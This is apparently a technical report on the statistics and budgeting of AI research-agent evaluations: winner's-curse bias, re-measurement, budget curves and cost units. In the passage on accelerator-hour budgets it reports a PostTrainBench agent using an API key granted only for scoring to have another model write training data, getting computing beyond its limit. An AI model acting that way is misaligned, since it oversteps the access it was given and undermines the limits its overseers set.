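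The gain also depends on how similar the variants are. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that the scores of different versions of one model are far from independent. If the scores are normally distributed and every pair has correlation ρ, the expected excess of the best score is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be for independent scores. For 27 variants, the expected excess is 2.0 standard deviations when ρ is 0 and 1.0 when ρ is 0.75. Outsiders see only the published score, so they cannot calculate the correlation or the excess.

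Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing the score of every variant and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The limit alone would leave some bias, because the best of three independent scores is still 0.85 standard deviations above average. Publishing every score lets readers account for the remaining bias.

Contest records also leave out failed attempts. In an earlier review of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR counted four records that credit an AI agent alongside a human, but the public history doesn't show how many attempts failed before them.

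### Measuring the winner again

The simplest remedy is to choose a winner, measure it again, and report only the new measurements. Including the score that won the selection brings back part of the bias. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of self-improving systems that detect faked medical images, the best configuration scored 87.0. Its average over three runs was 79.3, about the same as a control without learning. But that average includes the winning run. The two new runs scored 76.5 and 74.5, an average of 75.5. (Here a new run is the right check, because the study was choosing a method, not one finished solution.)

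Re-measuring only the winner takes fewer measurements than measuring every run several times. The next table compares three ways to use 16 measurements on the eight runs from the first example. All scores are in points above the mean.

| Use of the 16 measurements | True quality of the chosen run | Reported score | Standard error of the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two per run; choose and report by their average | 3.1 | 5.9 | not meaningful, because of the bias |
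| Two per run; choose by the first, report the second | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| One per run, then eight more of the winner | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The first method finds the best solution but overstates its score by 2.8 points. The third reports the most reliable score, though the solution it chooses is slightly worse. An evaluator who wants both the best solution and a reliable score needs more measurements.

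Timing one NanoGPT speedrun solution 40 times takes about an hour on an eight-GPU machine. Other research results cost far more to check. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it can see the value of a new training method for the largest models.

### Separate data for selecting and reporting

Repeating a measurement with the same test questions doesn't help if the error comes from those questions. A program that happens to suit 16 questions will suit them again, so the evaluator needs new ones.

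*FML-bench* therefore shows agents only validation scores during a run, then tests the version with the best validation score once on hidden data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using one hidden set to guide the search, a second to choose the final solution and a third to report its score. The first two sets take up 20% of the data the agent could otherwise have trained on. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from their experiments that evaluation noise, not memorized data, caused the "overfitting" reported in earlier work on such agents.

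A small fresh test set removes the bias but may leave a lot of uncertainty. Hu and Tang scored the first and final instructions of their 16-question loops on 64 new questions, which added a tenth to the evaluation budget. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. They also tried choosing a rewrite with half the questions and confirming it with the other half, but over whole runs this did no better than accepting every apparent improvement.

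Scoring the chosen solution on separate data gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, but that solution may not be the best one available. Van Hasselt proves that whenever a worse option might be chosen, such scores are on average too low as estimates of the best option's true quality. The highest measured score is on average too high as an estimate of the same quantity, and for some score distributions, including the normal distribution, no estimator is unbiased for every set of true qualities.

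Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these errors in experiments that compare versions of a product. In the first example, the winner's score is 7.1, its true quality is 2.6 and the best run's true quality is 4.3. The score is 4.6 points above the winner's true quality and 2.8 above the best run's. Choosing the winner instead of the best run loses 1.7 points of true quality. Re-measuring the winner corrects its score but doesn't recover those 1.7 points.

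### Shrinking the score toward the mean

An evaluator who can't make new measurements can adjust the winning score by calculation. If $\bar{x}$ is the mean measured score and $x_{\max}$ the highest, the adjusted score is

$$\bar{x}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}\,(x_{\max}-\bar{x})$$

In the example, multiplying the 7.1 points by 0.36 gives 2.6. The calculation requires the noise variance, which evaluators can estimate by measuring a few solutions repeatedly. They then subtract it from the variance of the measured scores to estimate σ².

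With eight runs, the measured variance of 25 has a standard error of about 13, so the estimate of σ² is 9 ± 13 and can be negative. The formula also assumes normally distributed scores, and it may shrink the score of a truly exceptional run too much.

Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on their loops' logs. With 16 questions, a winner's advantage over the other candidates in its round was overstated by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage brought this to within 0.6 points of zero. Shrinkage also removed most of the average bias in the gains of whole loops, but errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points because it can't remove errors that all candidates share.

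No correction is best in every case. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected score had the least bias when the options differed a lot. When the options were nearly equal, it was better to choose one using part of the data and score it on another part, then swap the parts and average the results. Corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable, which can hide a real improvement over the baseline.

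## How does the best score grow with the budget?

The best score usually rises quickly at first and then more slowly. On many tasks, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount until the score levels off. The best score also depends on whether the budget goes to one long run or several short ones.

### Building the curve

Evaluators draw a score-at-budget curve for single runs by recording each run's best score so far at each budget, then averaging across runs. Suppose an agent makes three 8-hour runs from starting code that scores 0. The first run reaches 0.4 after one hour and 0.6 after six. The second reaches 0.3 after three hours, and the third reaches 0.5 after an hour and a half. The average is 0.30 at two hours, 0.40 at four and 0.47 at eight.

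The same runs can show what several shorter runs would achieve. A budget B pays for k = B/t runs of length t, so the evaluator takes the best-so-far score of every run at time t, sorts these scores and applies the subset estimator:

$$\hat s(B,t)=\sum_{i=k}^{n} w_i\,x_{(i)}(t),\qquad k=B/t$$

After two hours, the three runs score 0, 0.4 and 0.5, so the estimated best score of two 2-hour runs is 0.47. One 4-hour run takes the same total time and scores 0.40 on average. Three runs are too few to estimate the best score of eight 2-hour runs.

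Evaluators also need to keep the intermediate solutions if they want to re-measure them later. *EverMine* (2026), a study of agents that do financial research, saves checkpoints without interrupting the agent or affecting what it does next. METR added error bands to its re-measured NanoGPT curves by resampling each solution's score within its measurement noise. The bands don't include variation between runs.

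Agents often stop before they have used their budget. PostTrainBench gives them ten hours on one GPU to improve a language model, but some stop after two to four hours on average, according to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, a 2026 post by METR staff (joelbkr). If evaluators carry the last score forward, the ten-hour point on the curve mostly reflects much shorter runs. METR's harness for NanoGPT nudged agents to continue for this reason.

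Comparing runs that happened to spend different amounts does not give a score-at-budget curve. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, runs that used more of their computing budget scored higher even when the agent and model were the same, with a rank correlation of 0.55. But an agent may run for longer because its search is going well, so the correlation does not show that more spending would have helped the runs that spent less.

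### Why a shortened run is not a short run

An agent with 16 hours may spend the first two reading the code and building test tools. If the evaluator cuts this run off at two hours, its score is zero. The same agent might have made a quick improvement if it had known it had only two hours. Curves made from shortened runs can therefore understate what a small budget achieves and make splitting the budget into several short runs look worse than it is.

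METR recommends telling both agents and people their budget and how their work will be scored, but notes that nobody knows how much difference this makes. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for research agents, shows the agent the cost of each call and lets it check its remaining balance. An evaluator can then change the total budget while keeping everything else fixed.

Separate runs at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours take 31 hours in total, while a single 16-hour run provides all five points. A quicker check is to make a few runs with a stated short budget and compare their scores with those of the long runs cut off at that budget. If the scores agree, the rest of the curve is easier to trust.

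### How to split 16 hours

Suppose single runs have a mean score of 0.30 after 2 hours, 0.45 after 8 hours and 0.50 after 16 hours, and scores at each length are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.20. The table shows the expected score of the selected run for three ways to spend 16 hours. The last column assumes a selector whose estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the true scores.

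| Split | Mean of one run | Perfect selector | Selector with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 2-hour runs | 0.30 | 0.585 | 0.442 |
| Two 8-hour runs | 0.45 | 0.563 | 0.506 |
| One 16-hour run | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Eight short runs are the best choice with a perfect selector but the worst with the weaker one. With the weaker selector, two 8-hour runs are slightly better than one long run. In this example, eight runs are best if the correlation is above 0.87, two if it is between 0.44 and 0.87, and one if it is below 0.44.

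Making twice as many runs at half the length is worthwhile if the gain from selection is larger than the drop in the mean score. With a perfect selector, going from one run to two gains 0.56 standard deviations, from two to four gains 0.47, and from four to eight gains 0.39. A weaker selector provides only part of these gains, so runs should be longer when the selector is less reliable.

Long runs also let an agent combine improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 of the changes together cut the training time by about 11%. If 20 separate runs had each found one of these changes, best-of-20 would have kept only the one that saved the most time.

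*Frontier-Eng* (2026) found a small advantage for long runs on ten engineering tasks. It divided 256 steps equally among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 independent runs, and expressed each score as a share of the best score in the experiment. The averages were 1.00, 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.91, respectively. Using four runs instead of one lowered the average by only about 1%, although the paper concludes that one deep run "dominates".

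*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) tested a similar choice inside a search program on three mathematical optimization problems. It varied the number of new candidates generated at each step and adjusted the number of steps to keep the total fixed. No setting was best for every model and problem. The paper suggests that taking more steps, with fewer candidates at each, mainly helps when the program is already improving a promising candidate, and can otherwise waste the budget on a weak one.

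A harness can also combine the two approaches. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) starts four agents from empty workspaces, gives each about 6% of the budget and continues with the best one. It branches again after a third and two thirds of the budget, each time keeping only the best branch. The agent can build on earlier work and still try different directions, but the method needs a selector at every branching point. The paper compares this method with single runs that use the full budget and with the best of four runs that use a quarter each.

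### Choosing the best split from the same data

An evaluator may try several splits at each budget and plot only the best result. The winner's curse then biases the curve upward, even if each split's estimate is unbiased. If three splits are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate will be 0.04 too high on average. With ten splits, the bias is 0.08.

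*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) plots the best score against the budget. Each budget can be split in different ways between the number of generations and the number of attempts per generation, and the curve shows the highest score from any split tested. The paper compares this curve with the scores from using the whole budget on one generation of independent attempts. The comparison favors refinement over several generations, because the curve takes the highest score from many splits, while the baseline uses one fixed split. Scoring the chosen split on separate runs would remove this bias.

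### Larger budgets in the UK study

In the UK AI Security Institute's study, McFadyen and colleagues also measured how scores grow with the number of tokens a run can use. They ran three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on the five main benchmarks. They added existing results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one with 71 hacking puzzles and one with a single simulated 32-step network attack. Together, the seven benchmarks covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

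Each model made five runs per task in each feedback condition. The cybersecurity runs had only one condition, in which models learned whether they had succeeded. On the five main benchmarks, each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens. When the record of a run became too long, the harness replaced older parts with a summary the model wrote, so that the run could continue.

The table shows the average score gain from a typical published budget to the study's larger one. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in budget.

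| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

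McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on both software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, improve little beyond typical budgets. For TerminalBench, the gain was small mostly because the budget was increased only slightly. Its score was rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit.

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models. The study counts a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget adds less than 0.3 points, or one point per tenfold increase. With 12 problems and five runs each, a single late success adds 1.7 points, so one run can determine whether a model appears to have plateaued.

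The rules of the evaluation can also cause a plateau. The harness ended a run if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, more than 90% of the runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way, before the budget ran out. A harness that made the model start again might have produced further gains.

### One deep run or ten shallow ones?

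McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it. The table shows the average share of tasks solved at the largest budget, and the total budget at which the ten runs overtook the single run.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs are better from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
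| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |

Ten runs helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where models answer questions without tools. But a task counts as solved if any of the ten runs solves it, and a user would find it hardest to tell which answer is right on these two benchmarks. Ten runs added only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, which let models run code. Runs on those three need many steps before they achieve anything, so splitting a small budget among several runs leaves them all unfinished.

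The 2.8-point difference on FrontierMath amounts to about two more successes among 72 model-problem pairs. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten shallow runs than with one deep run.

The shallow runs are the beginnings of the long ones, so the study may understate what ten runs could do if the models knew they had a small budget. The method can also overstate it, because for each task it pools up to five runs with feedback and five without, so every group of ten contains both kinds. If feedback changes the success rate, a mixed group is more likely to contain a success than ten runs that all have the average rate.

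The seven benchmarks show how much the shape of a curve can differ between tasks, but none of them consists mainly of machine learning research, so a research agent may gain more or less from a larger budget than these figures suggest.

### Why best-of-k often follows the logarithm of k

Best-of-k often rises by a similar amount each time k doubles, so it forms a straight line when plotted against k on a logarithmic scale. For continuous scores, this happens when the distribution has an exponential upper tail, meaning that the share of runs above a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount. For example, one run in 10 might score above 0.6, one in 100 above 0.8 and one in 1,000 above 1.0.

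The k-th run has a 1/k chance of being the best so far, because each of the k runs is equally likely to be the best. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean s, a new best score beats the old one by s on average, however high the old one was. The k-th run therefore adds s/k to the expected best score, and the total is

$$E[\max(X_1,\dots,X_k)]=s\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k\right)\approx s\,(\ln k+0.58)$$

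Once k is large, each doubling of k raises the expected best score by about 0.69s. In the example above, ten times as many runs raise it by 0.2.

Other tails give different curves, as the next table shows.

| Runs | Exponential with mean 1 | Normal, in SDs above the mean | Uniform between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2.72 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
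| 16 | 3.38 | 1.77 | 0.94 |

With normal scores, each doubling of the budget adds slightly less than the one before, but the curve stays close to a straight line over this range. Uniform scores have a fixed maximum, so their curve soon flattens. If the tail is heavier than exponential, each doubling adds more than the one before. The best score then depends mostly on rare high-scoring runs, which a small sample will probably miss.

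Pass-or-fail benchmarks can also produce a straight line because they mix tasks of different difficulty. On a single task, pass@k follows an S-shaped curve when k is plotted on a logarithmic scale. An agent with a 1% success rate has a pass@10 of 10%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@1000 of nearly 100%. Across a benchmark, each increase in k brings some harder tasks within reach. Suppose success rates range from 0.1% to 100%, with equal numbers of tasks in each tenfold range. The average pass@k is then 14% for one run, 42% for ten, 74% for 100 and 97% for 1,000.

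A straight line of score against the logarithm of the budget must eventually flatten, because no benchmark score can exceed 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows scores following an S-curve on mathematics and programming benchmarks. It also points out that both the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model and brute-force retrying can produce a straight line on such a chart. So a research agent whose score rises with the logarithm of its budget may be learning from its experiments or just making more attempts.

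A curve can also flatten well before 100%, because some tasks are much harder than the rest. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a failure rate with two parts:

$$1-\text{pass@}k=\frac{A}{k^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{k^{\beta}}$$

The first part starts larger but shrinks faster. With A = 0.9, α = 1, B = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the failure rate is 100% for one run, 17% for ten, 7% for 100 and 5% for 1,000. If we had only the first two values and assumed that every tenfold increase in runs cut the failure rate by the same factor, we would predict 0.5% for 1,000 runs, a tenth of the true figure.

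### RE-Bench: single runs level off, more runs keep helping

RE-Bench is METR's set of open-ended machine learning engineering tasks, which are closer to AI research than the tasks in the UK study. METR's researchers expected the scores of early models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to level off quickly, because the tasks seemed far beyond them. According to joelbkr, the first data seemed to show a slight levelling between 12 and 20 samples, but with more data the score curve kept rising.

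That curve shows the best score against the number of independent runs. Within a single run, the score does typically level off, even with time on a logarithmic scale. According to the post, a simple harness could avoid this plateau by making short attempts one after another and keeping the best. This works on RE-Bench because agents can usually see their true score while they work.

On ResearchGym too, Garikaparthi and colleagues found that single runs made most of their gains early and typically stopped improving after about nine hours. Agents then spent much of their remaining budget on retrying, debugging and repeating similar experiments. The researchers link this to agents losing track of their work as the record of it grows. If that is the cause, starting a new run could help more than extending the current one, as on RE-Bench.

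Restarting can't help with improvements that the agent is unable to find at all. Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the high branches. If a share λ of all possible improvements is within the agent's reach, and it finds them at rate r, then after spending x it has found

$$\lambda\,(1-e^{-rx})$$

Suppose an agent can find 30% of the possible improvements, and each run continues from the last and finds half of what remains of that 30%. The first run finds 15% of all possible improvements, the second adds 7.5% and the third adds 3.75%, so the total never exceeds 30%. This model fits the general shape of the RE-Bench curves, in which agents progress faster than people at first but level off sooner.

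In METR's re-measured curves for the NanoGPT speedrun, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 soon levelled off, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving roughly in line with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars. Those three could still plateau soon after that, since the apple-picking curve also looks nearly straight on a logarithmic scale before it flattens.

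## In what unit should an agent's budget be counted?

Evaluators of research agents should usually count the budget in dollars and include the cost of experiments. Other units are useful for narrower questions, such as how long a laboratory has to wait for a result. In the same comparison with an expert, an agent can get one run or dozens, depending on the unit.

### One expert attempt or 22 agent runs

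Suppose an 8-hour agent run costs \$30 in tokens and \$24 for an accelerator (a chip, such as a GPU, used to train models) at \$3 an hour. An expert works on the same task for 8 hours at \$150 an hour and uses the same accelerator. The agent's run costs \$54 and the expert's attempt costs \$1,224.

If the agent and the expert get the same number of working hours, the agent gets one run for each expert attempt. If they get the same amount of money, the agent gets 22 runs, though on one accelerator these would take 176 hours, or just over a week. If they get the same elapsed time, the agent gets as many runs as the laboratory can start at once, so a laboratory with 100 free accelerators could make 100 runs for \$5,400.

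Let $L$ be the expert's pay, $T$ the agent's token cost and $C$ the cost of the experiments, which is the same for both. The price of one expert attempt then pays for this many agent runs:

$$\frac{L+C}{T+C}$$

Leaving out the cost of the accelerator would raise the ratio from 22 to 40, while using 32 accelerators per attempt instead of one would lower it to about 2.5. The ratio approaches 1 as the experiments get more expensive, because they cost the same whether the agent or the expert runs them.

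### What each unit holds constant

| Unit | Holds constant | Favors | How to stretch it | How it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | number of fresh starts | agents with long, expensive runs | fit several attempts into one run | quickly, as runs get longer |
| Elapsed time | the wait for a result | fast models and laboratories with a lot of hardware | run more agents at once | quickly, as models and chips get faster |
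| Summed agent hours | running time added up over all runs | fast models and agents with many accelerators | add accelerators to each run | quickly, for the same reason |
| Tokens | text the model reads and writes | models with a high price per token and agents that experiment a lot | shift work to experiments or to helper models outside the count | quickly, as newer models use more |
| Accelerator hours | hardware for experiments | agents that reason a lot between experiments | use computing from outside | with each new chip, unless the rules fix the type |
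| Scoring calls | feedback on the true score | agents with large budgets for everything else | build a private copy of the scorer | slowly |
| Dollars | total cost | cheap models and buyers with discounts | use resources that have no listed price | quickly, but readers can recalculate it |

Time limits are easy to stretch unintentionally. Terminal-Bench (2025), which runs a leaderboard for command-line tasks, replaced one company's score with a footnote because the company had changed the time limits, though the organizers believed it had acted in good faith. Agents can also do more in an hour on better hardware. When METR gave its NanoGPT agents four eight-GPU machines instead of one and let them run experiments in parallel, the agents waited less and spent money on model calls about twice as fast, by METR's informal estimate.

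Agents can also get around a budget counted in accelerator hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100, a data-center GPU, to train a small language model for a particular test. One agent was allowed to use an OpenAI key only for scoring. After hours of failed training, it used the key to have another model write training data, which gave it computing power beyond its ten GPU hours.

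A limit on scoring calls affects some tasks much more than others. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports an average of 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations per agent run, so a limit of 14 calls would hardly affect the average agent in that study. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where confirming a solution took eight timings, an agent with 14 calls could confirm one solution and try six other ideas once each.

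### Why experiments belong in the budget

In METR's NanoGPT study, experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. An agent that used \$1,000 of tokens could therefore have spent between about \$3,300 and \$10,000 in total, and a plot of scores against tokens would not show the difference.

METR attributes this high share partly to its harness, which gave agents continuous access to 32 GPUs and was probably inefficient. The two human contributors it interviewed mostly worked on a single GPU, and each spent only about \$3,000 to \$4,000 on computing across all their records. So the share of money spent on experiments depends on the agent's access to hardware as well as on the task.

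But experiments can account for most of the cost even with one GPU. Rank and colleagues describe a run by Claude Opus 4.5 that lasted 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost \$4.62 in model fees. At the \$2.50 to \$3 an hour they assume for an H100, the GPU cost \$23 to \$28, or about 85% of the total.

Leaving out the cost of experiments can also distort comparisons between agents. Rank and colleagues put the model fees at \$600 to \$750 for Claude Opus 4.6 and under \$35 for GPT-5.2, apparently for a full set of 28 tasks. On fees alone, Opus cost at least 17 times as much as GPT-5.2. Ten GPU hours per task add \$840 to each agent's bill, and with that included, Opus cost less than twice as much. The two agents' scores were close, at 23.2% and 21.4%.

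### What a token count includes

A token budget may count only the text a model writes, or also the text it reads. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens, but they describe the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 total tokens in one place and 64,000 output tokens in another. The difference is small when a model answers a short question once, but very large for an agent, because each model call normally includes the whole record of the run so far as input.

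Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by its tools. The model writes 50,000 tokens in total but reads about 9.9 million, because each call rereads the record so far.

Most of those 9.9 million tokens are text that the model has already processed. Many providers cache, or store, the results of processing such text and charge less to reuse them. Suppose that input costs \$2 per million tokens, cached input \$0.20 and output \$10. The run then costs about \$20 without caching and \$3 with it, for the same number of tokens. Caches usually expire, so the full input price may apply again after an agent waits an hour for a training run.

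Limits in other units are hard to convert to tokens. A turn is one model call and its result. *OfficeTown* (2026) plots scores against turns but warns that turn counts aren't directly comparable as a measure of cost. McFadyen and colleagues converted the turn limits of SWE-Bench Pro to tokens by checking how many tokens their own agents had used when they reached each limit. A limit of 250 turns came to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. The lowest budget in common use was only 473,000 tokens.

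Token budgets also become outdated quickly. The usual budget for FrontierMath grew from 100,000 tokens to a million, and McFadyen and colleagues then raised it to ten million.

### Hours granted and hours used

The earlier claim that some PostTrainBench agents stop after two to four of their ten hours comes from joelbkr. The original paper gives a wider range. Rank and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours, and they give these averages for two other models:

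| Agent | Reasoning effort | Time used | Tokens used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | low | 3 h 44 min | 1.1 million | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | medium | 4 h 3 min | 1.0 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | high | 5 h 29 min | 1.9 million | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | medium | 53 min | 10.6 million | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | high | 1 h 39 min | 29.1 million | 17.8% |

The two agents had the same ten-hour limit, but at medium effort GPT-5.3 Codex used less than a quarter of the time that GPT-5.1 Codex Max did and 11 times as many tokens. Some of the token gap could come from different ways of counting cached input.

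A higher limit doesn't necessarily make agents work longer. Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs but dropped the experiment because agents often stopped well before the 10-hour mark. Telling agents to continue may work better. The PostTrainBench website lists separate "Reprompted" results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, in which the agent was told to continue each time it stopped early. WebEdge's *One Sentence Pushed GPT-5.4 to the Top of the AI Leaderboard* (2026), which relays a post by Hardik Bhatnagar, reports that GPT-5.4 had used only about 1.5 of its ten hours and that the prompt to continue raised its score from 20.2% to 28.2%. This account is second-hand, though its starting score matches the paper's.

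An evaluator could also use the spare time for more runs. At high effort, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete six runs in ten hours. Evaluators should report both the limit and the amount each agent used. They should also say who pays for unused time, because a GPU reserved for ten hours costs the same even if the agent stops after one hour.

The time limit can change between versions of a benchmark. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports that PostTrainBench v1.2 gives agents ten hours of cumulative execution time, not counting the final evaluation. PostTrainBench-Lite, a smaller version that OpenAI introduced in its GPT-5.6 system card, allows five hours, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026).

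### Changing prices, failed runs and the cost of selection

If token prices halve, the agent run in the first example costs \$39, and the cost of one expert attempt covers 31 runs instead of 22. If tokens were free, the number would rise only to 51, because the accelerator would still cost \$24. If token prices stay the same and the accelerator's price doubles, the number falls to 16. Evaluators should therefore publish the quantities behind a dollar figure, including input, cached and output tokens, accelerator hours by type of chip, and the date of the prices, so that readers can recalculate the cost.

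The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. GPT-5.4 costs more per token than GPT-5.2 but sometimes needs fewer tokens. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* reports that the cost of running one suite of tests rose by only 28%, from \$2,304 to \$2,951. The cost also depends on the mode a model runs in. Claude Opus cost \$1,451 on the same suite in its normal mode and \$4,970 in its maximum mode.

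The total should also include failed runs. On PostTrainBench, Qwen3 Max had the highest model fees, at about \$910. Many of its runs ended within three hours without producing a valid model, and its overall score was 7.4%, below the 7.5% of the untrained base models.

Published budgets may also leave out the cost of choosing among runs. McFadyen and colleagues don't count the tokens their judge models use, though they report where they used judges. If an expert paid \$150 an hour spends half an hour checking each run, the cost per run rises from \$54 to \$129, and the cost of one expert attempt covers nine runs instead of 22.

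### Fixed budget, fixed score or cost per success

An evaluator can fix the budget and compare scores, or fix a target score and compare costs. Which agent does better can depend on the budget or target chosen. Suppose agent A scores 0.5 for \$54 and gains 0.1 with every tenfold increase in spending, while agent B scores 0.4 for \$54 and gains 0.3. A scores higher at a budget of \$54, but B scores higher at \$540, with 0.7 to A's 0.6. Reaching a score of 0.5 costs \$54 with A and about \$116 with B, while reaching 0.7 costs \$5,400 with A and \$540 with B.

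Evaluations with a fixed budget are simple to run, and METR notes that most evaluations report scores this way. Some evaluators choose a low budget because agents with a larger one would solve nearly everything and their scores would be hard to tell apart. A single budget is enough if scores have levelled off at that budget, but readers learn little from it about agents that are still improving.

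Measuring the resources needed to reach a fixed target shows how fast that requirement is falling, but it can miss progress on harder problems. McFadyen and colleagues compared older and newer models on six benchmarks. The newer models could solve more tasks on all six but used significantly fewer output tokens per solved task on only four. Comparing token use only on tasks that every model could solve would have missed much of the improvement.

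The calculation also needs to include runs that miss the target. Suppose two of five runs reach the target, at costs of \$20 and \$30, and the other three miss it and cost \$54 each. The successful runs cost an average of \$25, but the evaluator spent \$212 in total, or \$106 per success.

For pass-or-fail tasks, METR describes a measure from Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues (2025) called the cost-of-pass. It divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

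$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{p}$$

An agent with a one-in-five chance of success needs five attempts on average to succeed, so at \$54 per attempt, a success costs \$270 on average. Stopping after a set number of failures doesn't change this figure, because it reduces expected spending and the expected number of successes by the same proportion. If each attempt also needs a \$75 check to tell whether it succeeded, the average cost of a success rises to \$645.

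Erol and colleagues also calculate the lowest cost per success on each problem, whether the success comes from a model or a human expert. If the expert always succeeds for \$1,224, the \$54 agent is cheaper whenever its chance of success is above 4.4%, or 10.5% with the checks. The user has to choose separately for each problem, because an average cost can hide problems that the agent never solves.

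### Which unit answers which question

| Question | Unit |
|---|---|
| Is an agent better value than an expert or another agent? | Dollars, including experiments, failures and selection |
| How soon can a laboratory have a result? | Elapsed time on specified hardware |
| Which agent makes the best use of the same machines? | Accelerator hours on one type of chip |
| Does more reasoning help a model? | Tokens, with a fixed allowance for experiments |
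| How much does an agent depend on feedback? | Scoring calls |
| How much do fresh starts add? | Runs with identical limits |
| How does an hour of agent work compare with an hour of human work? | Summed agent hours |

METR and joelbkr both prefer total cost for comparing agents with people, who don't use tokens. METR also suggests converting dollars back into hours of human work at the expert's wage, but finds this awkward when experiments make up much of the cost. At \$150 an hour, a \$10,000 NanoGPT run is equivalent to 67 hours of work, but 47 to 60 of those hours would represent the cost of GPU time.

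Dollars are a worse unit when a laboratory can't buy more of what it needs. If all its accelerators are busy, running an agent means giving up other experiments, which may be worth far more than the rental price. If an accelerator hour is worth \$30 to the laboratory instead of \$3, the cost of one expert attempt in the first example covers only five agent runs.

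## Is it fair to compare one human attempt with an agent's best of several?

The comparison is fair if the question is what a sum of money can buy, but not if the question is who does better per attempt. Suppose an expert and an agent are equally good, so their scores come from the same distribution. If the agent makes k runs and the expert makes one attempt, each of the k+1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. Leaving ties aside, the agent's best run beats the expert with probability

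$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

If an agent is only as good as a human expert per attempt, its best run has a 75% chance of beating the expert's single attempt when it gets three runs, and an 89% chance when it gets eight. On a benchmark of 20 tasks, best-of-8 would therefore beat the expert on about 18. A best-of-8 score of 17 wins out of 20 is no evidence that the agent is better per attempt.

Even a much weaker agent can look competitive when its best run is compared with an expert's single attempt. If both sides' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, an agent whose single runs beat the expert 16% of the time has an even chance of winning with the best of eight runs.

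If m experts each make one attempt, the best of k runs by an equally good agent beats all of them with probability k/(k+m). A single run therefore beats the best of two experts only a third of the time. Scoring the worst run also works against the agent. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) has models build AI agents for businesses and takes the lowest result on each test across three builds. This measures reliability, but the worst of three runs would beat an equally good human attempt only one time in four.

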